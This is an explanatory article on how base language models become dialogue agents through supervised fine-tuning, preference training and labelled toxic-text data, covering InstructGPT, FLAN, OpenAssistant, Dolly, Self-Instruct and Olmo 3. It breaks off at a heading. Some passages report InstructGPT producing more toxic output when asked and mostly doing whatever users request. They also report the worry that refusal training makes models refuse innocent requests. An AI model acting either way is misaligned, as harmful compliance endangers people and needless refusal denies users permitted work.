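# Instruction fine-tuning of language models and the labelled toxic text used to make them safe

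## How a text predictor becomes a dialogue agent

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes what is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and similar products run on language models, but a model that has only learned to predict text does not hold a conversation. Developers turn it into a dialogue agent, a model that answers its input instead of continuing it, largely by training it further on prompts paired with good responses. This step is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or instruction tuning. Developers also pay people to read toxic text (hateful, violent, sexually abusive, harassing or encouraging self-harm) and label it by type, so that software can learn to recognise such text and keep it out of training data and answers.

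People call the products of both jobs "labelled data", which makes them easy to confuse.

### Predicting the next token

Language models process text in tokens, which are whole words or parts of words. Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives the usual size of that vocabulary as 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. No list of whole words could be complete, because new words appear constantly, but a model that uses tokens can split an unfamiliar word into several pieces.

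The model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given the tokens so far. In Barolo's illustration, after "The study found that", a model might give "participants" 8 per cent, "women" 6, "men" 5 and "students" 3, with the remainder spread over thousands of other tokens. To produce text, the software picks one token according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. The loop stops when the model produces a special end-of-text token or reaches a length limit. A dialogue agent produces its answers through the same loop, because fine-tuning changes only the probabilities.

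Training uses the same prediction task. Developers give the model the opening of an existing passage and check how much probability it assigned to the token that came next. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the correct token would get slightly more probability. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer is whichever token comes next in it, so developers can train on trillions of tokens to produce what is called a base model.

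A base model learns a lot this way. In an example from *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (Patel, 2025), a decent base model continues "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin". But it may respond to a question with more questions. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) gives the prompt "What is the capital of France?", which a freshly pretrained model may follow with the same question about Germany and then Italy. Quiz questions in the training text mostly appear next to other quiz questions, so another question is a likely continuation. The same can happen with requests. Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, told Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, that if the company's base model GPT-3 was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might continue with requests to explain climate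 change and the big bang to a six-year-old.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) shows several prompts with side-by-side outputs from GPT-3 and InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. One prompt, shortened and translated from French here along with both outputs, is a request for a story.

| Prompt | GPT-3 (base model) | InstructGPT (tuned model) |
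|---|---|---|
| Write a short story about a frog who travels through time to ancient Greece. | Write a story about a child curious about the games of the gods … Write a story about a young man's adventure in a distant age … Write a story about a schoolchild with an imaginary friend … | The frog was lost and worn out. She had one aim, to get to ancient Greece. The first problem was transport … |

The middle column is a good prediction of how a page of writing exercises would continue. A base model answers a question when an answer is the likely continuation. Another of Ouyang and colleagues' prompts asks what a list does in a short computer program. GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options and no answer, as an exam paper would, while InstructGPT explained the list's purpose, though not quite correctly. They chose these prompts to show the contrast but did not select among the outputs, and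 they note that GPT-3 does answer the programming question about half the time.

Users can improve those odds by putting a few worked examples before the request, a technique called few-shot prompting. This helps, but OpenAI's labellers still preferred the outputs of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3 with worked examples in 71 per cent of comparisons. They preferred them to those of GPT-3 without examples in 85 per cent.

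### The order of training in 2026

In pretraining, developers train the model to predict the next token in an enormous collection of web pages, books, code and other text. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it to reproduce good responses to prompts, using essentially the same objective but far less data. In preference training, they train it to favour responses that people, or another model standing in for people, judged better than the alternatives. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics or programming, a program checks each result, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Everything after pretraining is called post-training, and *WildTrace* (2026) describes current post-training in these terms.

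SFT comes before reinforcement learning because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does some of the time. Verma ran into this problem while training a search agent. Before any fine-tuning, the agent's search queries were malformed, so every attempt failed the format check and got the same score, which left nothing to reinforce. After a short round of SFT on a few hundred well-formed examples, some attempts passed and others failed, and the same reward worked.

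Pretraining is by far the largest stage. For the largest GPT-3, Ouyang and colleagues put pretraining at 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computation, SFT at 4.9 and the reinforcement learning version at 60. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which was published with the data and code for every stage of its models, reports calendar time instead. The 32-billion-parameter model spent about 47 days in pretraining and its follow-on stages, on up to 1,024 processors, and about nine days in post-training. Those nine days include running each stage several times with different settings, so a single pass would take less time.

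Many developers now insert a stage called midtraining between pretraining and SFT, which makes it less clear what counts as a base model. Ettinger and colleagues used 100 billion tokens at this stage and mixed in instruction data and worked reasoning to prepare the model for later training. According to *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025), a growing number of mainstream models get instruction data at this point. Text written by chatbots has probably leaked into pretraining too. For that reason, *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) treats davinci-002, an older OpenAI model, as a comparatively clean example of a base model, and newer ones such as Llama as doubtful. Responding to a question with more questions is therefore best thought of as the behaviour of GPT-3 in 2020. A base model from 2026 was very likely trained on plenty of question-and-answer text and may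 just answer.

Not everyone follows the standard sequence after SFT. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes SFT, then reinforcement learning across many subjects, then the training of twelve specialist models, which are finally combined into one. It lists no separate stage for preferences. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, treats SFT and reinforcement learning as tools to use as needed rather than as fixed stages, with users' feedback on each release starting the next round.

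The best-known kind of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The fine-tuned model writes several responses to the same prompt, and labellers rank them. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings by giving each response a score, which is higher for responses the labellers would probably have preferred. The dialogue model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the dialogue model to make high-scoring responses more probable, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the model it started as. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this the canonical pipeline but notes that companies rarely go through it just once and instead keep updating the rankings and the reward model. The dialogue model drifts towards whatever the labellers favour. Ouyang and colleagues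 had told their labellers to reward admissions of uncertainty, and they suspect that this is why InstructGPT, when asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball straight at a pumpkin, replied that nobody could accurately predict it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is an alternative that needs less computation because it trains the dialogue model directly on pairs of better and worse responses, without a reward model.

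### Three kinds of labelled data

Developers pay people called labellers to supply three kinds of data. A demonstration is a response for the model to imitate during SFT. Models also write many demonstrations. A preference ranking records which of several responses to the same prompt is better, and developers use it in preference training. A category label records which kind of toxic text, if any, a passage contains. Developers usually use these labels to train a detector, a separate classifier that recognises toxic text.

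In an invented example, a user gives a model the prompt "The dog next door barks all night. Write my neighbour a note that will make him do something about it," and the model produces three responses. Response A is a civil note asking the neighbour to bring the dog in after ten. Response B is four paragraphs on the history of noise regulation. Response C tells the neighbour that he and the dog will both get hurt.

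| Labeller's task | What the labeller has on screen | What the labeller produces |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The prompt, written guidelines and an empty box | A note, composed from scratch |
| Preference ranking | The prompt and responses A, B and C | An order: A, then B, then C |
| Category label | One passage, for instance response C, and a list of categories | A tag: "violence", with perhaps a finer tag for threats |

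The third labeller does not write any prose or judge whether the note would work. The passage could come from a web forum, so this labeller may not need the prompt or any language model. For example, the labels used to train Detoxify, a public detector, did not teach a chatbot how to reply. According to *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), Detoxify learned from nearly 2 million comments that people had labelled for research on unintended bias in classifiers.

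Category labels and demonstrations are different kinds of data, and different workers often make them. About 40 contractors, hired by OpenAI through Upwork and Scale AI, produced the demonstrations and rankings for InstructGPT. They were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Workers in Kenya labelled toxic text for OpenAI under a separate contract. OpenAI screened its InstructGPT contractors partly on how well they could identify and respond to sensitive prompts, so people who write demonstrations also see ugly material. They see it among requests for summaries and career advice, while people who label toxic text work mainly with such material.

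### Why base models produce toxic text, and what the category labels are for

Next-token prediction trains a model to imitate its training text, whatever that text contains. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), GPT-3 learned to predict internet text "rather than to safely perform the language task that the user wants". If a prompt resembles the start of an abusive forum thread, a model that predicts well will probably continue it with abuse.

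This happens at small scale too. BabyLM is a research competition in training language models on at most 100 million words, from a corpus meant to suit a child. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) reports that models trained on this corpus nonetheless produced toxic text and hate speech. It also reports that a later analysis found racist and sexualised sentences in the corpus, and a higher share of toxic material than in the training text of larger models such as BERT. The organisers have since released a cleaned version of the corpus.

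A model's output also depends on the kind of document it is continuing. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* drew 4,096 short passages from each of its models and scored them with Detoxify. Placing the address of English Wikipedia in front of the text lowered the average toxicity score, even for a model with ordinary pretraining. The address did not change that model itself, but it made the text the model was continuing look like an encyclopedia page.

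Training on good responses did not stop InstructGPT from producing toxic text. Ouyang and colleagues found that it produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful output. Without that request the advantage disappeared. When the prompt asked for toxic output, InstructGPT's was much more toxic than GPT-3's, because a model that is better at following instructions is also better at following harmful ones.

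Developers therefore want to recognise toxic text directly. They use category labels, mostly through a detector, to filter training data, block outputs and choose prompts for refusal training.

Filtering happens before pretraining, when a detector scores documents and the developer drops those that score badly. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe the results as mixed, partly because automated filters also remove harmless writing in dialects such as African American English. Blocking happens once the model is in use. The detector checks each response, and the software withholds any that the detector flags. When OpenAI released InstructGPT, it conceded that the model could still produce toxic and violent text unprompted, and promised content filters of this kind.

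For refusal training, developers need prompts that a model should turn down, and a detector can pick out candidates from a large pool of real prompts. Patel describes the resulting training examples, each of which pairs a question likely to draw a harmful answer with a refusal. Each example combines the two kinds of data, since the category label helps developers find the prompt, while the refusal, which a person or a model still has to write, is a demonstration.

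## Collecting prompts and having people write the responses

To build a human-written training set, a developer has to find prompts, recruit people to answer them, tell them what a good answer looks like, and catch the bad answers. OpenAI did all of this for InstructGPT, and Ouyang and colleagues recorded the process in detail in 2022. Their record is still useful, even though the model is long out of date, because it shows the choices behind each step and later projects borrowed from it.

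### Finding the prompts

OpenAI wanted to train on real customer requests, but customers of the original GPT-3 rarely typed plain requests, presumably because GPT-3 handled them badly. Instead, they wrote text for it to continue, such as a numbered list of baby names with the first two filled in. So OpenAI asked its labellers to write the first prompts.

Labellers wrote three kinds of prompts. A plain prompt was any task the labeller could think of, as long as the tasks were varied. A few-shot prompt was an instruction with several worked examples, such as an instruction to give the sentiment of a tweet, followed by tweets marked positive or negative. A user-based prompt was based on a use that someone had described when applying for access to GPT-3. One labeller first rewrote these applications as vague task descriptions so that the others could not identify the applicants.

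OpenAI trained a first InstructGPT model on this material and released it to customers in early 2021, which gave them a reason to type instructions that OpenAI could collect. It took prompts only from the Playground, a web page for trying out its models, and not from customers' own products. It alerted Playground users that it might train on what they typed. OpenAI dropped prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, kept no more than about 200 from any one organisation, and filtered personal information out of the training prompts. It put each organisation's prompts entirely into training or entirely into testing, so that it tested the model on requests from customers whose prompts were not in the training data.

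| Training stage | Prompts from labellers | Prompts from customers | What labellers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | One demonstration per prompt |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of four to nine responses |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The writing took less work than the total of about 13,000 demonstration prompts suggests. OpenAI made several training examples from a single few-shot instruction by sampling different sets of the labeller's worked examples. The answers were also short, with a median length of 18 tokens for labeller-written prompts and 39 for customers' prompts.

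The ranking set had about 33,000 prompts, each with several responses to rank. Ranking K responses produces K(K − 1)/2 pairs of a better and a worse response, which is 6 pairs for four responses and 36 for nine. The reward model therefore learned from roughly ten times as many pairs as prompts.

### Choosing and instructing the writers

OpenAI gave candidates four tests before choosing its team of about 40. They marked prompts and responses that were sensitive, meaning likely to provoke strong negative feelings, whether through toxicity, sex, violence or politics. They ranked responses to customers' prompts. They wrote responses to sensitive prompts that called for tact, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7. Finally, they named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, and it used the answers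 to this last question to assemble a team that could together recognise offence against many kinds of people. It looked for roughly 75 per cent agreement with the researchers on the first two tests and a grade of 6 on the third, but used its judgement to make the final choice.

Two of the screening tests rewarded agreement with OpenAI's researchers, so they favoured people who already shared the researchers' judgements. The screening also prepared the team for sensitive material, which the demonstration writers seldom encountered. Where labellers recorded whether a training prompt was sensitive, they marked 0.9 per cent of the demonstration prompts and 6.9 per cent of the ranking prompts as sensitive.

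Nineteen labellers answered a voluntary survey about themselves. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22 per cent, and Americans 17 per cent. About three-quarters were under 35, and 17 of the 19 had a degree. Seventeen agreed that OpenAI paid them fairly, and the other two were neutral. This is weak evidence about how the whole group felt, because fewer than half of the team replied and those who did were answering the people who had hired them.

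New labellers went through an onboarding process, worked from written instructions and could put questions to the researchers in a shared chat room. OpenAI found that two labellers preferred the same response 72.6 per cent of the time. In an earlier OpenAI project on summarising text, the researchers themselves had agreed with one another 73 per cent of the time. A more serious weakness is that, to save money, OpenAI had only one person label most comparisons, so for most prompts there is no way to tell whether a second labeller would have made the same choice.

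### When helpfulness and harmlessness conflict

OpenAI wanted responses to be helpful, truthful and harmless, and its instructions explained what each meant. A helpful response answers the question the user meant to ask, even if it was badly worded, and does not ramble. A truthful response corrects false premises. If someone asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, for example, the response should explain without hedging that she didn't. A harmless response avoids threats, abuse and dangerous advice.

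The three aims conflict when a user asks for something harmful. While labellers were producing the training data for InstructGPT, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness first. For the final evaluation, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because that was what it really cared about.

Ouyang and colleagues explain that putting harmlessness first in training would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests, which they left for later work. They worried that it would learn to refuse innocent requests too. They also thought that what a model refuses should depend on where people use it, since a request for toxic text might come from someone building a toxicity detector. The resulting model mostly did what users asked, which they call perhaps its greatest limitation.

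The evaluation instructions set out in detail how to weigh helpfulness against truthfulness and harmlessness. Labellers could rate the more helpful of two responses higher only if it was much more helpful, it was only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task was not in a high-stakes area such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice. In borderline cases, they were to ask themselves which response they would rather get from a customer assistant.

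OpenAI at first asked labellers whether a response was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because labellers could only guess how someone would use the text. It instead asked narrower yes-or-no questions, including whether the response contained sexual or violent content or denigrated a protected group. The answers resembled the category labels used to train toxic-text detectors, but OpenAI collected them to evaluate InstructGPT. Such content appeared too rarely in responses to customers' prompts to show a reliable difference between models.

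### What the training achieved

OpenAI trained its supervised model on the demonstrations for 16 passes, or epochs. After the first pass, the model got worse at predicting demonstrations held back from training, a standard sign of overfitting, but further passes raised both the reward model's scores and people's ratings of the responses. Predictions can get worse while responses improve because prediction is measured against the exact wording of the held-back demonstrations, and a good response can use other words. OpenAI started the RLHF model from a separate supervised run of only two passes, with some pretraining text mixed in.

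In the comparisons that followed, labellers liked the RLHF models' responses most, followed by those of the supervised model, GPT-3 with worked examples in the prompt, and GPT-3 without them. Training on demonstrations alone thus improved responses more than prompting did, and training on rankings improved them considerably further. Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 85 per cent of the time, and to the supervised model about 73 per cent of the time. They also preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the largest GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times its size.

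InstructGPT also made things up less often. On tasks such as summarizing, where the response should use only information from the prompt, it invented details 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3.

InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 only when the prompt asked for respectful output, and it showed no significant improvement on bias. The bias tests used pairs of nearly identical sentences, such as one calling a mechanic "he" and another calling the mechanic "she", and measured how much more likely a model was to produce one than the other. InstructGPT's probabilities were about as lopsided as GPT-3's, and an instruction to be respectful made them more so. Ouyang and colleagues found no clear pattern in the bias results. The instructed models seemed more confident in their outputs whether or not those outputs matched a stereotype, so the tests may partly measure confidence.

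### Rewriting existing datasets as instructions

Existing datasets were a cheaper source of human answers. Researchers had spent years building them for particular language tasks, such as translation or deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Every example already had a correct output and lacked only an instruction.

Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, added instructions to 62 datasets and used them to train a Google model called FLAN. For each dataset they wrote ten templates, which are instructions with gaps that a program fills from the examples. In a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, a template might ask whether the second sentence is true if the first one is, and the existing label supplies the answer. Up to three of the ten templates reversed the task, for instance by asking the model to write a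 film review instead of judging one. A few hundred templates thus produced a very large number of prompts and responses.

To test whether FLAN had learned to follow instructions in general, Wei and colleagues grouped the datasets by type of task, trained on all but one type, and tested on the one they had left out. Without any worked examples, FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, although it had 137 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion. The same model did much worse on new tasks when they trained it on inputs and outputs without instructions, so the instructions themselves mattered, not just the training on the tasks.

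FLAN's instruction training did little for tasks that already amounted to finishing a sentence, helping on only three of seven datasets. It also made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new kinds of task. Wei and colleagues suggest that the training tasks may have used up a small model's whole capacity. Size cannot be the full explanation, because the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT did well, though its test prompts were much like its training prompts.

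Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, gathered prompt templates through an open call to researchers. Thirty-six people at 24 institutions contributed 2,073 templates for 177 English datasets. They had few rules, the main one being that a fluent English speaker new to the task had to be able to understand the prompt. The project left out potentially harmful content, so its collection is of little use to a developer who wants a model to handle harmful requests well. The resulting model, T0, had 11 billion parameters, about a sixteenth as many as GPT-3, and matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets of kinds it had not trained on. Training on more templates per dataset also made T0 less sensitive to a task's wording.

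OpenAI tested both collections against its own data by fine-tuning GPT-3 on about a million examples from each. Labellers preferred InstructGPT's responses to the FLAN version's 78 per cent of the time and to the T0 version's 79 per cent. The comparison with the supervised model is more informative, because that model was trained on only about 13,000 demonstrations, without rankings. Labellers still preferred its responses to either version's about 70 per cent of the time.

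Ouyang and colleagues give two reasons why models trained on research datasets did worse in OpenAI's test. Those datasets favour tasks that a program can grade, such as classification and question answering, which made up about 18 per cent of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 per cent. The datasets also rarely contain the variety of requests that real users make. Both reasons are plausible, but the test favoured OpenAI's models because they had been trained on prompts from the same source as the test prompts. It is fair to conclude that developers should collect prompts resembling the ones their models will receive. Ouyang and colleagues thought that the best general model would combine the two kinds of data.

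### Volunteers and employees

Researchers outside the large companies had little human-written dialogue to train models on. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to fix this by collecting dialogue from more than 13,500 volunteers through a website. One volunteer wrote an opening prompt, others wrote competing replies in the role of the assistant, and others wrote follow-up prompts. Each opening prompt thus grew into a tree, in which any path from the first message is a possible conversation. Volunteers also rated the messages and ranked the replies.

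The project collected 161,443 messages in 35 languages, mostly English and Spanish. It attracted far more prompts than replies, because writing prompts was popular and replying well took research. Of 66,497 conversation trees, 52,159 never got past the opening prompt and only 10,968 were complete.

The unpaid volunteers who wrote replies had long, practical guidelines. They had to stay polite to rude users, check facts against credible sources, ask what an unclear request meant, and leave no typos. They also had to warn of the dangers and recommend a professional when a question involved medicine, law or chemistry. They were to decline requests for illegal or highly inappropriate content, but otherwise to inform the user of risks rather than refuse whole subjects. Prompt writers were not to make requests that the assistant could only refuse. This rule kept volunteers away from ugly material,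 but it must also have left the collection short of refusals.

The site used a points system for quality control. Volunteers earned more points when others ranked their replies highly and lost points when others marked a reply as spam. Moderators also had a "Trollboard" listing the users whose messages drew the most complaints. Pasted ChatGPT answers were a particular problem, so moderators banned people who posted them, and the project searched for telltale phrases such as "as a large language model". Kilcher and colleagues acknowledge that some of these answers probably got through.

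The claim that models trained on the data improve consistently is slightly too strong. On a set of standard language tests, the average score of the 40-billion-parameter Falcon rose from 72.3 to 74.0, but that of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia fell from 60.33 to 60.28. The fine-tuned Falcon outscored ChatGPT on a rating of chatbots' answers but scored only 0.09 on a programming test, against ChatGPT's 0.72. Training on volunteers' conversations seems to have made these models' answers more pleasant without making the models much more capable.

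Databricks, a data software company, trained its first instruction-following model, Dolly, for $30 on a dataset of ChatGPT's outputs. Customers immediately asked whether they could use it commercially. According to Databricks' *Free Dolly* (2023), the answer was "probably not", because OpenAI's terms forbid training competing models on such outputs. So in March and April 2023, more than 5,000 Databricks employees wrote 15,000 pairs of prompts and responses, about three each. Databricks released the pairs for anyone to use, along with a new model, Dolly 2.0.

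The staff wrote in eight categories, seven of them from the InstructGPT paper. They could copy reference passages from Wikipedia but could not use any other website or generative AI. Halfway through, they were also allowed to answer colleagues' questions if they could reasonably expect to answer correctly. Databricks admits that it kept the guidelines short so that people would finish, and warns users that this may have made the data less consistent. Chief executive Ali Ghodsi also turned the work into a game, as he explained in Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data for a ChatGPT rival* (2023). This approach presumably cost little, since the writers were already on the payroll. But at three pairs per person, they had little time to learn the job, whereas InstructGPT's small team had months of feedback from researchers.

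### Whose preferences the model learns

Ouyang and colleagues list the people who shaped InstructGPT, rather than claiming, as papers on this kind of training often do, that it was aligned with "human preferences" or "human values". Labellers wrote and ranked responses, researchers wrote the labellers' instructions and settled doubtful cases, and customers wrote the prompts that determined the tasks it was trained on. The customers came from a waitlist that began with OpenAI employees and so was skewed towards their contacts. People whom the model might affect but who didn't use it had no say in its training.

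OpenAI checked whether it had merely captured the tastes of 40 individuals. It hired a second group of labellers who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test, and they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did. In another test, OpenAI trained reward models on the rankings of four-fifths of its labellers. These models predicted the choices of the remaining fifth with 69.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 72.4 per cent for the labellers whose rankings they were trained on. The models had evidently learned preferences that the labellers shared. But the second group came from the same agencies as the first, so its result is weak evidence about the preferences of people who would never take such work.

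Open recruitment did not produce a more representative group. In a survey of 270 OpenAssistant contributors, 89.1 per cent identified as male and the median age was 26. The survey was posted on the project's chat server, so it probably over-represents the most enthusiastic contributors. A few very active users also wrote a large share of the messages. Ghodsi told Tech Brew that the Dolly writers were mostly men at a technology company, with "very few doctors, very few musicians".

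Different people could also want different things from the same prompt, and no choice of labellers removes that problem. Ouyang and colleagues point out that averaging labellers' preferences may be the wrong way to handle disagreement. For example, when a text mainly affects a minority group, a developer might want to give more weight to labellers from that group. Ouyang and colleagues also suggest training models that can adopt the preferences of different communities, though someone would still have to decide which communities to include.

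### What people are still hired to write

A developer no longer needs thousands of people to answer everyday requests, because existing models can answer them. *Towards Alignment-Centric Paradigm* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of instruction tuning, lists three sources of training pairs: human writing, responses from a stronger model, and examples that a model generates and then improves. Human writing costs more and is harder to scale, so it makes most sense where a model's answers are not good enough to copy.

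One remaining use of human-written examples is as a seed for generating more. Databricks suggested in 2023 that a model could generate millions more prompts by using those written by Databricks employees as worked examples, and the self-improving methods that Han and colleagues describe also start from a small set of instructions. Another use is in specialist fields. Han and colleagues call the human source "expert annotation", although they include crowdsourced writing in it, and they stress fields such as healthcare and finance, where accuracy is essential. The scarce skill in those fields is probably judging whether an answer is right, which a fluent writer cannot do without the training.

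## Generating responses with other models and choosing which to keep

Models wrote most of the responses in the large open datasets of 2025 and 2026. This makes it easy to produce enough prompt-response pairs, so the hard part is keeping the prompts varied and filtering out bad responses without reading millions of them.

### From 175 tasks to 52,000

In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3 to generate its own training data. They and their labmates wrote 175 seed tasks, each with an instruction and one worked example. To get new instructions, they prompted GPT-3 with a numbered list of eight existing ones, six written by people and two generated earlier by the model, and had it continue from number nine. The method relies on a base model's tendency to follow a request with more requests, which also makes it a poor chatbot.

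GPT-3 then wrote worked examples for each instruction. For most tasks, it wrote the input first and then the output. In classification tasks, this order produced examples skewed towards one label. When the task was to spot grammatical errors, for instance, GPT-3 mostly wrote grammatical sentences. For classification tasks, Wang and colleagues therefore had it generate the label first and then write an input to match.

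A program filtered the data using simple rules. It rejected a new instruction if its ROUGE-L score against an existing one was 0.7 or more. ROUGE-L measures similarity by the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. The program also dropped instructions containing words like "image" or "graph", because a text-only model usually can't handle such tasks. Finally, it removed duplicate examples and examples with the same input but different outputs. This left 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples. The dataset cost about $600 in fees to OpenAI.

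One of the researchers checked 200 of the examples and found that 92 per cent of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58 per cent of the outputs were acceptable. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on the data nevertheless raised its score on a benchmark of unfamiliar tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, almost level with the 40.8 of an early InstructGPT model. The benchmark measures word overlap with a reference answer, and the original GPT-3 did badly on it largely because it produced rambling text and did not stop when it should have. Much of the gain probably came from learning what an answer looks like, which a model can also learn from wrong answers in the right format.

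Training on correct answers still produced a better model. Wang and colleagues kept the instructions and inputs but had a newer InstructGPT model rewrite the outputs, and the resulting model did 10 per cent better in human ratings. Training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one, is called distillation.

Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, used distillation from the start. Beginning with the same 175 seed tasks, they had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 write 52,000 instructions and responses for less than $500. They then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, Meta's base model, in three hours for less than $100. In a blind comparison by five of the researchers, Alpaca won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89. The comparison used single requests for things like emails and social media posts, and the researchers warned that it might be too small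 and narrow. It shows that a small model can cheaply learn to answer everyday requests much like text-davinci-003, but provides little evidence about harder ones.

A developer can also start with the responses. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, took passages that people had written on the web and had a model write an instruction that each passage might answer. The same model then picked out the best pairs. After two rounds, their version of LLaMA scored higher on a public leaderboard than every other LLaMA-based model that had not used distillation. The method is attractive because people wrote the responses, so the model only has to write the instructions.

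### Generating several answers and keeping the good ones

Software picks a model's tokens partly at random, so a model that fails at a problem once may solve it on another try. In rejection sampling, the developer therefore generates several responses to each prompt, keeps the ones that pass a check or score best, and trains on those. If a model solves a problem in a fraction *p* of independent attempts, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model that solves a problem one time in ten has about an 81 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts.

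Filtering works best when a program can check the responses, for example by comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with a known one, or by running code. To make training data for Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues collected programming problems and had QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, write up to 16 solutions to each. They ran the solutions on test cases that GPT-4.1 had written and discarded those that failed. They similarly filtered responses to prompts with precise constraints, such as a word limit, using a small checking program for each type of constraint.

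Automatic checks miss some errors. Code can pass every test and still fail on an untested input, and a model that writes tests can get them wrong. In mathematics, a correct final answer may follow from faulty steps. Rejection sampling also skews the data towards easy problems. If a model attempts each problem 16 times, it produces about 14 usable solutions to a problem it solves nine times in ten, but only one or two to a problem it solves one time in ten. A developer can limit this skew by capping the number of solutions kept per problem.

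No program can check whether a story is good or advice is wise. When prompts ask for these, developers can have a reward model or another language model score the responses, although the data will then reflect the scorer's preferences. They can also rely on the model that wrote the responses to produce good ones. For Olmo 3's reasoning model, Ettinger and colleagues took chat responses from DeepSeek R1 and used general filters to remove incomplete reasoning, excessive repetition and mentions of other AI developers.

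The last step is to remove test questions. Prompts from the web or older datasets may include questions from the benchmarks the developer will use to evaluate the model, so a high score may only show that the model has seen the answers. For Olmo 3, a program broke each test question into overlapping sequences of eight tokens and dropped any training example that contained at least half of them. It ignored generic phrases and strings of single-character mathematical symbols, which would have caused false alarms. Exact matching cannot catch a thoroughly reworded test question.

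### What a current dataset contains

The published data for Olmo 3 include one SFT dataset for Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly, and another for Olmo 3 Think, which writes out its reasoning first. The table totals the sources by subject, and its Think figures come from the version of the dataset for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Subject | Instruct: examples | Instruct: share | Think: examples | Think: share |
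|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat and precise instructions | 446,371 | 20.7% | 448,769 | 19.8% |
| Mathematics | 269,937 | 12.5% | 857,566 | 37.8% |
| Programming | 328,614 | 15.3% | 669,354 | 29.5% |
| Logic puzzles and other checkable reasoning | 470,454 | 21.9% | 0 | 0% |
| Use of tools, such as web search | 227,579 | 10.6% | 0 | 0% |
| Safety | 110,295 | 5.1% | 89,642 | 4.0% |
| Science | 103,825 | 4.8% | 99,269 | 4.4% |
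| Multilingual | 99,987 | 4.6% | 98,597 | 4.3% |
| Other | 95,050 | 4.4% | 5,271 | 0.2% |
| Total | 2,152,112 | | 2,268,468 | |

Mathematics and programming make up two-thirds of the Think dataset. The dataset has far fewer distinct problems than examples because many prompts appear up to 16 times with different responses. The largest source, with 753,000 mathematics examples, probably contains only about 50,000 problems. Ettinger and colleagues describe checking that the reasoning in this source was complete, but they don't describe checking that the answers were correct.

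Both datasets reuse some older human work, including about 7,000 prompts each from the OpenAssistant volunteers. In the Think dataset, though, DeepSeek R1 wrote new responses to those prompts. The Instruct dataset also includes about 90,000 examples from FLAN. Its largest source of everyday requests is WildChat, a collection of real people's conversations with ChatGPT, which supplies about 302,000 prompts.

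To decide on the proportions, the Olmo team trained models on a base mixture of 100,000 examples, then added up to 100,000 from one category at a time and compared the results. For the Think dataset, adding precise instructions raised the score on a test of following such instructions from 35.7 to 70.4, but lowered a programming score from 35.4 to 25.0. In the Instruct tests, which used the older OLMo 2, adding safety data lowered the average over eight benchmarks from 29.0 to 27.0. None of the eight measured safety, so the averages don't show whether the data made the models safer. Adding safety data does not always lower the average, which rose from 39.2 to 40.9 in the Think tests.

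### A thousand examples or several million

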